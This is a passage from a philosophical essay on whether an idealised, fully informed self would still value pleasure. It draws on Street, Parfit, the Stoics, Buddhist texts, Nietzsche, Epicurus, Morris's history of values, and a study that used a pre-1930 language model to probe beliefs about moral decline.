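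Street answers that value depends on our attitudes. In one version of this view, which she gives as an example, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their evaluative judgements against each other. This is very close to an extrapolation theory, and it avoids the dilemma because it treats the attitudes evolution gave us as a starting point rather than a record of independent facts.

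Realists often answer that pain, at least, is bad whatever our attitudes. Street asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the person who has it doesn't mind it. If realists say it can, they face her example of a patient with a broken leg whose medicine makes him enjoy the sensation. He has good reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to believe that the sensation is one of them. If they say it can't, then part of what makes a sensation a pain is that the person is inclined, before any reflection, to want it to stop. Its badness then depends on that inclination, which is an evaluative attitude. Street says a similar argument applies to pleasure.

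Both Street and Rawlette discuss patients who have had certain drugs or brain surgery and report that they still feel the sensation of pain but that it no longer bothers them. Street thinks these patients have lost an attitude, while Rawlette thinks they have lost a feeling of badness that normally accompanies the sensation. She argues that this badness can't consist in avoiding something or planning to avoid it, because people can pull away from harm by reflex without feeling pain, and newborn babies feel pain although they can't make plans. But the attitude Street describes can be as simple as distress, which a baby can feel. The two accounts are therefore closer than they seem, since on both, a patient who has truly stopped minding has lost what was bad about the pain.

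The extrapolation hardly depends on which of them is right. An idealised self that can still enjoy things will be inclined to want its pleasures to continue, and that inclination already counts in favour of pleasure. On Street's view, though, the inclination is an unreflective attitude, and the self might overrule it after careful reflection.

### Did creatures hate pain before it was useful?

Some utilitarians have tried to use debunking arguments to support their own view. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, which undermines the belief that we should. But they think evolution can't explain belief in universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters as much as any other's. Ancestors who acted on that principle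 would have spent their time helping other people's children survive. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we recognise the principle's truth through reason, which evolved because it solved other problems.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone. If evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. So the argument that debunks partiality also debunks our beliefs about well-being, and we would have to promote everyone's good equally without knowing what it was. The views of well-being most likely to escape debunking would be strange ones, such as the view that we should devote ourselves to ascetic contemplation, because holding them wouldn't have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

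De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated this objection, replying that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none is worse off than the others and the debate between them stands as it did before. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is so great, and then discover that someone brainwashed them all into thinking he is. They should admit that they have no reason to think he is great, rather than resume their disagreement. He might still be great, since debunking removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false.

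Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, questions the evolutionary explanation of our attitudes to pain. A creature that hates pain already has a strong motive to avoid injury, so the *belief* that pain is bad adds little to its chances of survival. The hatred still needs explaining, and the usual explanation is that injuries hurt and creatures who hated being hurt lived longer. Bramble suggests instead that creatures may have hated pain from the beginning, before injuries caused any. Mutations may then have made injury painful for some of them, who survived because they avoided whatever caused this feeling they already hated. If so, natural selection explains why burns hurt but not why we hate the pain. Bramble thinks we may hate pain because it is bad, and that its badness may be so obvious that even simple creatures can detect it.

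Bramble admits that our hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury could instead have evolved together, and that the debunking argument would then succeed. He objects that any feeling would have served the purpose, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred. But a creature that had evolved to hate pain would probably think the same. Bramble replies that we want many things not to happen without finding them aversive in the way that pain is. This shows that pain differs from other things we dislike, but not that it would feel the same to a creature that didn't mind it. The cases of patients who stopped minding their pain suggest that it might not.

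His order of events is possible, but he offers no biological evidence for it. If it is right, it would also support the case for pleasure, since creatures might have wanted pleasure before they got it from food.

Sinhababu instead argues that our knowledge that pleasure is good is a by-product of reliable introspection. Introspection evolved to be reliable, he thinks, because a creature that couldn't tell what it was experiencing would have perceived its surroundings badly and probably died young. Street had considered by-products, and found it incredible that a specialised ability to grasp truths about value, or a human eye, could arise by accident. But Sinhababu doesn't need a specialised ability, because he thinks we detect goodness in the same way as brightness. His defence therefore succeeds only if goodness, like brightness, is something we can feel.

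### Why honey tastes good

Suppose the woman who eats honey from a bees' nest learns that she enjoys sweetness because her ancestors needed energy, and those who enjoyed sweet food got more of it. Sweetness is thus what Heylighen calls a vicarious selector, a stand-in for natural selection. What should she conclude?

Suppose a woman learns that she likes honey because a taste for sweet food helped her ancestors survive when sugar was scarce. She should reconsider whether honey is good for her health, because that taste may mislead her now that sugar is plentiful. But she has no reason to doubt that honey tastes good. If bark had kept her ancestors alive, she might have loved the taste of bark. She would then have thought it good to enjoy bark, and it is difficult to see what mistake she would have been making. She can therefore accept that evolution explains which foods she enjoys and still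 believe that pleasure is good.

Whether she *should* change her mind depends on her theory of value. If she is a realist, Kahane's challenge applies to her, and she needs some support for her belief besides her natural tendency to hold it. Sinhababu would say she can find that support by tasting the honey again. If she thinks that what is good for her is whatever she would care about after reflection, she has learned how her enjoyment arose but hasn't discovered an error in it. No fact about her ancestors makes her enjoyment of honey incorrect, whereas the cult members held a belief about their leader that might have been false.

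She might still come to resent her taste for honey, as Fred resents his hatred, on the grounds that it exists only because it was useful to her ancestors. But her curiosity and her love for her children have the same kind of origin. If that were reason enough to give up a value, she would have hardly any values left with which to judge the result.

### A man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, since he knows that the operation will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he hates the pain as anyone would. Parfit thought the man was irrational, because the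 day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain.

If a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is simply irrational, a proper extrapolation of his values would remove that indifference. In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street disagreed with Parfit that he is irrational. On her view, a person's reasons depend on his own values, so a man whose indifference was consistent with everything else he valued would have no reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's pain. She thinks this seems absurd mainly because we don't imagine him in enough detail. Anyone we know would remember last Tuesday and dread the next one, and someone who truly didn't would be very unlike us. She calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. Another is Allan Gibbard's version of Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and makes no mistakes of fact or logic.

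If Street is right, information and consistency don't force everyone to value pleasure, and someone could still be a coherent eccentric at the end of their reflection. But that doesn't mean a human is likely to become one. The woman with the honey already cares about her future enjoyment. Something in the extrapolation would have to change that, and neither facts nor consistency alone gives her a reason to treat Tuesdays differently. Parfit and Street give their eccentrics strange values from the start, so the examples show how much depends on the starting psychology.

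Even Parfit's man minds pain while he is in it, and it is hard to imagine anyone who wouldn't. On Street's account, a sensation that he had no inclination to stop wouldn't be pain. He could judge on reflection that his present pain didn't matter, but he would have to maintain that judgement while wanting the pain to end.

### How much does "pleasure is good" mean?

Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, that may not settle much, because "good" can be a weak or a strong claim. On the weak reading, there is nothing wrong with pleasure, other things being equal, and people often come to want it. Hardly anyone denies this. On the strong reading, it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, more is always better than less, and no experience without pleasure is worth having for its own sake. These claims are about how to live as well as how pleasure feels. Two people can enjoy honey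 equally while only one of them thinks more of it is worth a long climb. If the honey tastes the same to both, we can't work out from its taste which of them is right.

The hedonist Sinhababu replies that when his pleasure increases, he can tell that things have got better, so introspection supports the claim that more pleasure is better. Rawlette cites studies by Michel Cabanac in which people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on a single scale, then tended to make the choices that produced the highest total. This is evidence that people can compare pleasures, but it doesn't show that they ought to maximise the total. A hedonist can also say that the person who won't climb is thinking of her sore feet, or relying on some belief that doesn't come from introspection. But if hedonists explain away everyone who disagrees with them, they can no longer claim that introspection shows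 everyone the same thing.

For hedonic value to survive, the idealised self must value pleasure, but she doesn't have to maximise it. It isn't enough for her to have no objection to pleasure, since she can have no objection to pebbles without valuing them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different objection to the appeal to introspection. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), he considers the idea that we experience the goodness of pleasure as directly as the redness of a red sensation, so it can't be other than it seems. He argues that this doesn't help a non-naturalist, who holds that the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself and outside the natural world. Being directly acquainted with a pleasure doesn't explain how she could know about this further thing. In comments on another of his essays, Carlsmith suggests that the idea appeals to people because consciousness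 is already so confusing that direct access looks as though it might solve the problem, but the original question remains unanswered.

Rawlette and Sinhababu can reply that goodness is nothing beyond the pleasant quality itself, so whoever feels the quality has found the goodness. This answers the objection but weakens the conclusion. On this view, an idealised self could agree that honey produces the quality, and agree to call the quality "goodness", without wanting any honey and without missing any fact.

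### Her pain, her pleasure and the stranger's

The appeal to how things feel works best for a person's own present pain, because anyone in pain is inclined to want it to stop. If an idealised self decided that her pain didn't matter, her decision would conflict with that inclination whenever she was in pain.

An idealised self would feel less pressure to count pleasure as good than to count pain as bad. A woman who goes without honey for a year may not miss it, but she can hardly overlook a burn. If the idealised self had ascetic habits, she might seldom have the experience that is supposed to convince her that pleasure is good. A well-conducted extrapolation would let her have it, and she would then probably count the enjoyment as worth something. But she couldn't tell from the feeling how much it was worth, so she might still give it up for almost anything else.

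It is much harder to show that she must care about the pleasure of the stranger across the river. Sinhababu argues that if she sees that her own experience of yellow is bright, she must think that anyone with exactly the same experience is having a bright one. So if she sees that her enjoyment is good, she must think that his is too. This is a reasonable inference about what his experience is like, but she can accept that the honey is just as delicious to him and still not care whether he gets any.

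Rawlette gives three reasons why the woman should care about the stranger's pleasure. First, when Rawlette is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to, and she assumes that other people's pain gives her the same obligation. Second, the feeling does not specify who should act on it. Third, she argues that a person is only a chain of connected experiences, beliefs and desires. On this view, nothing deeper connects the woman to her future self, so if her own pleasure tomorrow gives her a reason to act, the stranger's pleasure does too.

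The claim about how pain seems is the least secure, because an early human who relied on partners and had never met a kind stranger might feel that her pain gave only her partners a reason to help. If the feeling includes nothing about who should act, it leaves that question open. The argument about personal identity is better, but it can also lead in the opposite direction. If her future self is no closer to her than a stranger is, she could care more about the stranger or less about her own future. Parfit's man, who doesn't care what he will feel on future Tuesdays, already does the second in part. As in Fred's case, consistency alone doesn't determine which she should choose.

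### Two boxes

Imagine two sealed boxes that cost the same to create, one containing people in pain and the other containing people enjoying themselves. Given a choice between creating both and creating neither, many people would choose neither. Whether this preference would survive extrapolation is disputed.

It seems to take less to make a life bad than to make it good. Pain is an inner state, and enough of it ruins a life whatever else is going on. But much of what people want, such as real friends, lies outside their own minds, so a life of pleasant feelings alone may lack much that matters.

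The opposing argument is that people who choose neither box are comparing severe pains with mild pleasures. Most of us can think of a terrible pain, but few have felt an equally intense pleasure. Evolution may explain this. Animals look for easy ways to get pleasure but not for easy ways to get pain, so selection has limited how easily they can get pleasure. Food becomes less delicious as we fill up, for example, and play becomes boring. Someone with complete control over a nervous system might be able to produce pleasures so intense that people who had felt both would accept a second of the worst pain for a second of the best pleasure. People already accept pain for the sake of love or children, and mice will cross an electrified floor to reach tastier food. If people prefer neither box because they have never felt such pleasures, their preference depends on ignorance, and extrapolation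 should weaken it.

However, rebuilding someone's nervous system does more than inform her, because it might also change her values along with her pleasures. A series of such changes could leave her wanting nothing but paperclips, which would be drift, so she has good reason to be cautious. But she should be equally cautious about dismissing experiences she has never had. People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but don't suffer from it. If a woman with this condition were due to be cured tomorrow and tortured the day after, she would be foolish not to mind. If unfamiliar pains matter to her, it would be inconsistent to ignore unfamiliar pleasures just because she can't yet imagine them.

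Treating the two consistently still doesn't settle what to do about the boxes. The pain and the pleasure are equal in the sense that one person would accept the pain to have the pleasure, but in the boxes, the people who suffer get none of the pleasure. Someone could accept that exchange in her own life and refuse to impose it on two different people. If her preference came partly from imagining feeble pleasures, knowing pleasure better would probably remove that part. But she could still refuse to make one person suffer for another's enjoyment, however much pleasure she had known, because that refusal doesn't depend on how intense the pleasure is.

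## What happened to the value of pleasure when moral outlooks changed?

Many people who thought hard about pleasure for years disagreed that it is good, which we would not expect if anyone who attends to pleasure can see its value. Some influential thinkers reasoned their way to a low opinion of it, and whole societies have changed what they admire. None of this was a proper extrapolation, because the thinkers lacked facts that we have, and the societies changed because of hunger, war and money as well as argument. Still, history is the only record of people revising their values over centuries. For each revision, we can ask what exactly people rejected and whether they rejected it because of a factual mistake.

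### Pleasure and armpit hair

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that only virtue is good. They called everything else indifferent, but thought some indifferent things, such as health, were worth choosing when virtue wasn't at stake. According to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, the Stoics didn't count pleasure among the things worth choosing. Zeno's successor Cleanthes thought it had no value in life. Archedemus, a later Stoic, thought pleasure was natural, like armpit hair, but agreed that it had no value.

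That is about as close as any major school has come to dropping the value of pleasure, but the Stoics kept more than it suggests. The Stoic speaker in Cicero's *On Ends* lists freedom from pain among the things we have reason to prefer. The ideal Stoic also feels joy, though joy isn't what makes the Stoic's life good. The Stoics often used "pleasure" to mean the excitement of someone who mistakes wealth or a good dinner for a real good, and "joy" to mean the gladness of someone who has the real good, virtue.

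The Stoics' main rivals, the followers of Epicurus, said that every animal seeks pleasure from birth. The Stoics answered that an animal first tries to preserve itself, and that pleasure is a by-product of finding what suits it. In one of his letters, Seneca describes a child learning to stand. The child falls, cries and tries again, putting up with pain to do what its nature requires. A tortoise on its back also struggles to turn over, though Seneca says it isn't in pain.

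Seneca's examples count against psychological hedonism, and a newborn's liking for sugar doesn't refute them. But they are about what infants pursue. To reach a conclusion about what is worth having, the Stoics also relied on the belief that a rational god had arranged nature for the best. An idealised Stoic might lose that belief, and the child's persistence would then tell him only about children. (Scholars disagree about how much Stoic ethics depends on its theology.)

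Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, argued that pleasure is not a good because some pleasures are disgraceful and nothing disgraceful is good. No discovery about the gods would affect this argument. But someone can accept that some pleasures are disgraceful and still say that enjoyment is good unless it is disgraceful, much as Fred could say that enjoyment counts only when nobody suffers for it.

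### The leper and the coals

Early Buddhist texts object mainly to craving. In one discourse of the Pali canon, the oldest complete collection of Buddhist scriptures, the future Buddha has starved himself almost to death and gained nothing. He remembers sitting under a rose-apple tree as a boy, absorbed and happy. He asks himself why he should fear a pleasure that has nothing to do with sensual desire, and starts eating again. The discourses recommend the pleasures of meditation but warn against becoming attached even to those.

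The Buddhist discourses are much harder on the pleasures of the senses. In the discourse to Māgandiya, the Buddha describes a leper who relieves his sores by scorching them over burning coals. Once a physician has cured him, he doesn't envy other lepers their coals, and he would struggle if strong men dragged him towards the fire. The fire was just as painful before, but his damaged senses made it seem pleasant.

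This is very close to an ideal advisor theory, because the cured man has known both conditions and is better placed than the leper to judge the coals. But the comparison assumes that ordinary pleasures are like relief from an illness, which is plausible for a smoker's cigarette and much less so for honey eaten without much hunger. The Buddha offers his own life as evidence, since he lived in palaces before he found something better. However, people who become monks and remain monks are a selected group, like the philosophers who answer surveys about the experience machine.

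With better information, people might give up some of the beliefs behind the rejection of pleasure. The texts teach that craving leads to rebirth and so to more suffering. If there is no rebirth, death ends each person's suffering anyway, and escaping from craving is less urgent. The claims that pleasures don't last and that craving them hurts don't depend on rebirth, but someone could accept both and still welcome pleasure when it comes. Because liking and wanting are separable in the brain, people may even be able to lose much of the craving and keep the enjoyment.

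In another, more radical discourse, the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta says that nibbāna, the state in which craving has ended, is happiness. A monk called Udāyī asks how it can be happiness when nothing is felt there. Sāriputta replies that it is happiness precisely because nothing is felt. Someone who agreed with him would still want everyone's pain to end but might not value pleasure. Given the choice, such a person would presumably create neither a box of people in pain nor a box of people enjoying themselves.

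### Nietzsche and the uses of suffering

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche called it naive to judge the worth of things by pleasure and pain, which he thought merely accompany what matters. He believed the discipline of great suffering had produced every advance in humanity so far, and he despised the wish to abolish suffering. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the "last men" have comfort, warmth and small pleasures, believe they have invented happiness, and want nothing more.

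Nietzsche denied that pleasure is the highest good, but he was not hostile to joy. *Zarathustra* celebrates it, and *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) attacks ascetics at length. A woman who shared his view could still think that honey makes her day better, as long as she didn't think such pleasures were enough for a good life.

Nietzsche's high opinion of suffering rests partly on causal claims. *The Gay Science* (1882) suggests that pleasure and displeasure may be so closely tied together that whoever wants as much as possible of one must also have as much as possible of the other. It adds that the Stoics were consistent in asking for little pleasure in order to have little pain. If people could write great music or feel intense joy without having suffered, this reason for welcoming suffering would disappear. Nietzsche might still have admired people who overcome resistance more than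 people who have nothing to overcome, and information about causes wouldn't change that preference.

### A little pot of cheese

Epicurus, who taught in Athens at the same time as Zeno, thought that pleasure was the goal of life and that this needed no argument. According to Cicero, he held that we sense it, as we sense that fire is hot, snow is white and honey is sweet. Epicurus therefore made an appeal similar to Sinhababu's appeal to introspection more than two thousand years earlier.

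Epicurus's method also resembles an extrapolation. He taught physics because he thought true beliefs about nature would free people from their fear of the gods and of death, and he expected pleasure to keep its value once those fears had gone. But he thought that pleasure reaches its limit when pain and anxiety are absent, and that further luxuries vary it without increasing it. He asked a friend to send him a little pot of cheese so that he could have a feast when he wanted one. If Fred adopted this view, he would still value enjoyment, but he would no longer think that roast pig made his life better than bread did.

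Two thousand years later, Bentham tried to explain in his *Introduction* (1789) why people had turned against pleasure. He described a "principle of asceticism", the view that actions deserve approval to the extent that they reduce happiness. Bentham thought it began with people who noticed that certain pleasures lead to greater pains, then forgot why they had objected to those pleasures and condemned pleasure in general. He thought philosophers kept it up because they hoped for admiration, and religious people because they feared divine punishment. On this account, ascetics have cared about pleasure and pain all along and, like Fred with box A, would change their minds if they learned the facts.

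That diagnosis fits some ascetics. On the historian McMahon's reading, Augustine thought that true happiness was unattainable in this life, and he would have had to reconsider if he had stopped believing in heaven. But Chrysippus condemned disgraceful pleasures for being disgraceful, and Nietzsche thought that comfort made people small, so neither had merely miscounted the consequences. Bentham's own position also relied on a doubtful psychological belief, that only pleasure and pain motivate us, so more information would have weakened it too.

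None of these thinkers, except possibly Cleanthes and Archedemus, clearly held that feeling good is worth nothing when everything else is equal. They argued about which pleasures to pursue, what to give up for them, and what frame of mind to enjoy them in. Most ranked freedom from pain above intense enjoyment, and Nietzsche, who did not, valued pain for what it produced.

### Mr George's donkey

Most people never read philosophy, but their values have still changed. The historian and archaeologist Morris begins *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) with a story from a summer he spent on a dig in a Greek village. An old man the students knew as Mr George rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When one of the students asked why she wasn't riding, Mr George said that she didn't have a donkey.

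Morris attributes his surprise to differences in how societies get their energy. Foragers, farmers and users of fossil fuels need different kinds of organisation, and each kind rewards different values. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence, while users of fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Mr George largely had a farmer's values, and the students had those of an industrial society.

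*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) summarises how competition changes values. Foragers can't accumulate much, and anyone who resents a bully can walk away and camp elsewhere. Farmers have to stay with their fields. Those who accept orders can organise more labour and larger armies, so over time they replace neighbours who don't take orders.

Morris's evidence comes from archaeology, history and anthropologists' descriptions of living societies. According to a LessWrong review of his *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, perhaps 10 percent of people in an average foraging group died by violence, compared with about 5 percent in an average farming society and 0.7 percent of people today. The figure for foragers is rough, because ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and recent ones live mainly on land that farmers didn't want.

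Morris's critics mostly say that he groups together societies that differ too much. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that the classicist Richard Seaford considers classical Athens too large an exception to treat as a qualification, and that the historian Jonathan Spence finds Morris's picture of the past bland. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much simplification a problem needs. Ranalli adds that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors ruled many farming societies and brought their own code of honour. Merchant cities such as Athens and Venice also had fairly modern values without fossil fuels. Ranalli thinks this was because of how they organised trade, not how much energy they used.

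Morris discusses only hierarchy and violence, not pleasure, but he suspects that most other values would follow a similar pattern and says that critics could refute him by finding some that don't. Pleasure would be a good test. If his theory extends to it, we might expect farming societies, which need obedience and long hours of work, to preach restraint, and industrial societies, which need customers, to praise enjoyment. Ranalli thinks that some values, such as security and autonomy, persist through all three of Morris's stages, and pleasure could easily be another.

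### From good luck to good feeling

The history of the word "happiness" gives some indirect evidence. For *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, Oishi, Graham and colleagues (2013) asked collaborators in 30 countries how their most authoritative dictionary defined the word. Luck or good fortune appeared in 24 of the definitions, all but those from the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. The Norwegian definition of *lykke*, for instance, lists destiny first and a lasting feeling of enjoyment fourth.

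The researchers then traced the change in American English. All the early editions of Webster's dictionary they found, starting with 1850, mentioned luck, fortune or fate. The 1961 edition marked "good fortune" as an archaic meaning. Because dictionaries lag behind speech, they also collected every use of "happy" and "happiness" in the State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010, and two coders judged whether each referred to good fortune. In 1812 President Madison called the country's condition happy because food was easy to get and wages were high. After about 1920 presidents rarely used the word that way, and in 2003 George W. Bush spoke of "seniors happy with the current Medicare system".

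American books changed at about the same time. Before 1920 the phrase "happy nation" appeared 2.82 times as often as "happy person", and afterwards only 0.18 times as often. Oishi and colleagues link this to the consumer culture of the 1920s, when advertisers began to sell the pleasure of using a product (one soap promised "the skin you love to touch").

Morris's theory might lead us to expect this pattern, and American presidents did use the older meaning less as income per person rose (a correlation of −0.40). But almost anything that rose steadily between 1790 and 2010 would show a similar correlation. Across the 30 countries, income had no significant connection with whether the dictionary mentioned luck. That result doesn't support his theory, but it isn't a decisive test, since all 30 countries now use fossil fuels.

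A larger difficulty is that a word's meaning can change without a change in what people value. Madison's listeners surely knew that being full feels better than being hungry, whether or not they called the feeling "happy". The history that Oishi and colleagues take from McMahon suggests that opinions about happiness changed as well. After Augustine, Thomas Aquinas allowed that people could have partial happiness on earth, and Martin Luther taught that Christians should be merry. But these thinkers disagreed much more about whether happiness was available, and whether God approved of it, than about whether it was worth having.

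### Would our ancestors be ashamed of us?

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that people in the past would not see the shift from resignation and self-denial towards enjoying life as the progress it can seem to us. By their standards we have degenerated in some respects, since most of us care much less than they did about honour or our extended families. Someone who had fought a duel over an insult might think that we had given up something precious for comfort.

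A reader of Armstrong's replied that the old and new values are indirect attempts to reach the same hidden objective. If both sides examined their values closely enough, they would find that they cared about honour, or its modern replacements, for the same reasons. On this view, the surface values could change without any real loss, and we could even measure progress towards the deeper one. Armstrong agreed that honour and anger have useful functions, such as signalling that a person will not put up with being cheated. But he said that people also come to value them for their own sake, just as they like sex and don't merely want to spread their genes.

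The reply works for a duellist who fights for his neighbours' respect, would probably say so if asked, and would happily get it another way, but it fails for one who would defend his honour even if nobody ever found out. If he should give up honour for the sake of its hidden function, then by the same reasoning the woman with the honey should give up sweetness for any equally good source of energy. The reply was meant to show that little of value has been lost, but in this form it would also justify giving up pleasure.

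It is hard to say how the duellist would judge our attitude to pleasure. He might well complain that we rank comfort above too many other things, but he could do so and still count pleasure as good.

### A conversation with 1930

We can't interview people from the past, but we can now question language models trained only on text written before a certain date. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used one called Talkie, which was trained only on English text published before 1930. They wanted to know whether talking to it would weaken the "illusion of moral decline", a common tendency to believe that people used to be morally better than they are now.

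An experiment randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to Talkie or to a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued "being kind, honest, nice, and good". They then learned which model they had, chatted with it briefly, and played a guessing game. In the game, they saw the start of a sentence, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her, and predicted whether their model would call the situation good, bad or neither, and why. Each person did this for four sentences, with up to three attempts at each, then chatted with the model again and repeated the ratings.

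| | 1930 model (121 people) | Modern model (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 before, 4.66 after | 5.54 before, 5.39 after |
| Rating of people today minus rating of people 100 years ago | −0.80 before, 0.07 after | −0.61 before, −0.54 after |
| Thought people value being good less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% before, 40.5% after | 53.8% before, 50.4% after |

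The gap between past and present shrank by 0.79 points more in the group that talked to the 1930 model (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Almost all of the change came from lower ratings of the past, and neither group significantly changed its opinion of people today. Participants who used the 1930 model were more likely than the others to say that it had changed how they saw the past and present, but hardly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values.

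Yakura and colleagues point out some weaknesses in the design. The two models differ in size, style and ability as well as date, and participants knew when they were talking to a historical one. They also tended to ask it about women, race and homosexuality, where attitudes have changed most, which may have lowered their opinion of the past in general. The second ratings came minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

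The experiment is still decent evidence of what people in 2026 think of 1930, but, as Yakura and colleagues say themselves, it isn't evidence of what people in 1930 thought. Talkie extends a written record that educated people produced and institutions chose to keep. Even a perfect informant from 1930 would supply only the starting point of an extrapolation. Someone would then have to give that person more knowledge and longer reflection to learn what they would value, whereas the experiment gave those to its living participants. Moreover, its ratings were about kindness and honesty, which people can value highly whatever they think of pleasure.

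### The renegade's illness

Morris concludes that moral philosophers who look for a single best system of values are probably wasting their time. According to The Humanist's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard criticises him for inferring that there are no real values. Ranalli makes a related objection, that Morris confuses the kind of society that wins with the kind people would want to belong to. Ancient Rome, for example, lasted for centuries but kept slaves.

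Competition between societies can spread a value without improving anyone's judgement. If a king conquers all the bands that despise kings, respect for kings becomes common even though he hasn't persuaded anybody. An extrapolation has to leave such changes out. If a farmer stops scorning idle pleasure after finding out that no god punishes idleness, that is some evidence about what his idealised self would value. It wouldn't be evidence if he stopped because his village had started to mock hard workers.

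Many real changes in values come partly from new circumstances and partly from new knowledge. Suppose the farmer buys a tractor, has his first free afternoon in years, and decides that idleness is rather good. His new circumstances changed his mind partly by showing him what leisure is like, which an idealised self would also need to know. It can also be unclear whether someone's values have changed. As a student, Morris went to Kenya determined not to have underpaid local people working for him, but ended up hiring women to cook and fetch water. He took this as a sign that values follow the local source of energy. Pitetti answers that Morris had depended on poor people's labour in England too, and that Kenya only made it visible. Similarly, someone who scorns pleasure while poor and enjoys it once rich may have valued it throughout but been unable to afford it.

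The best historical cases are individuals who moved from one view to another. Dionysius of Heraclea studied under Zeno and accepted the Stoic view that pain is neither good nor bad. Then he fell ill and suffered so much that he left the Stoics and declared pleasure the goal of life. In Cicero's version, he argued that pain must be an evil because he had spent years on philosophy and still couldn't bear it. An Epicurean would say that Dionysius had finally learned what pain is like, while a Stoic would say that pain had broken his judgement, as torture might. His change of view was an improvement if the Epicurean is right and drift if the Stoic is right, and we can't tell which from the story alone.

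John Stuart Mill's father and Bentham brought him up to promote the general happiness. In 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at once, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that he never stopped believing that happiness is the goal of life, but came to think that people reach it only by aiming at something else. He also gave more weight to poetry and feeling, and later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. So pleasure kept its value for Mill through a crisis and much reflection, although he hardly started from a neutral position.

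A fair test would need many people like Mill, from different starting points. It would have to record what they thought of their own enjoyment, of a stranger's, and of pleasure compared with everything else, both before and after they learned something true. It would also need a comparison group, which surveys of philosophers lack. Some people would have to learn the same things in a different order, since order alone may determine their final views. The opinions of those who disagreed would also have to be kept. Such opinions have often been poorly preserved. Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of the philosophers, credits Epicurus with about three hundred rolls, of which we have three letters, some collections of sayings and scraps of charred papyrus.

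To get closer, Yakura and colleagues suggest further training a historical model on one person's writings up to some date, then testing how well it predicts what that person wrote later. With Mill, researchers might stop in 1826 and ask the model about happiness. But even a model that predicted Mill's later views perfectly would be predicting the combined effects of his depression, his marriage and his arguments. It would not tell us what he would have thought if only the arguments had changed his views.

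## If the idealised self drops what we value, whose judgement counts?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill decides which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both well which they prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If all or almost all of them choose the same one, it is the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. If a fool prefers his own life to that of Socrates, Mill says, it is because the fool knows only one of the two.

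An idealised self is meant to be a judge of this kind, with far more experience than any real person has. Suppose the woman with the honey is a forager who enjoys it but doesn't care whether the stranger across the river gets any. Suppose also that her idealised self has tried everything anyone could compare with honey, and reports that enjoying honey was never worth anything. By Mill's test, the woman seems to be in the fool's position, because she has less experience than the self who disagrees with her.

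But Mill doesn't trust everyone who has tried both. He knew that many people love the finer pleasures when they are young and settle for laziness later. He thought people easily lose the capacity for these pleasures when they have no time or company for them. They then choose the only pleasures they can still enjoy. The woman can say the same of her idealised self, who may dismiss honey because it no longer tastes of much to her.

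This reply looks like a way to disqualify any judge who gives the wrong answer, unless we can independently check what the judge can enjoy. In the honey case, we could give the idealised self some honey and see whether she likes it. If she doesn't, she no longer knows both sides. If she likes it as much as ever and still thinks the enjoyment is worthless, the woman can't dismiss her so easily.

Mill's test is also too narrow for our question, because its judges only rank one pleasure against another. A judge who prefers poetry to honey may think both worth having, so her preference can't show that she has stopped valuing pleasure.

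### One mind for every life

In a 1994 article on theories that appeal to full information, the philosopher David Sobel doubted that anyone could have enough experience to judge all the lives a person might lead. A description may not convey what a life is like to live, so the judge may have to live them all. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. If the judge remembers her other lives while living this one, she won't experience it as the Amish person does.

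The idealised self might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. That would make each experience accurate, but Sobel saw little reason to trust the opinion of someone who had just received the memories of thousands of lives, since the shock might drive her mad.

The forager's honey is a small example of this difficulty. She tastes it after a hungry day and a hard climb, and it is the sweetest thing she has ever tasted. A judge who remembers ten thousand desserts can't taste it that way. The judge may report accurately that honey is nothing special to her and still not know what it was like for the forager.

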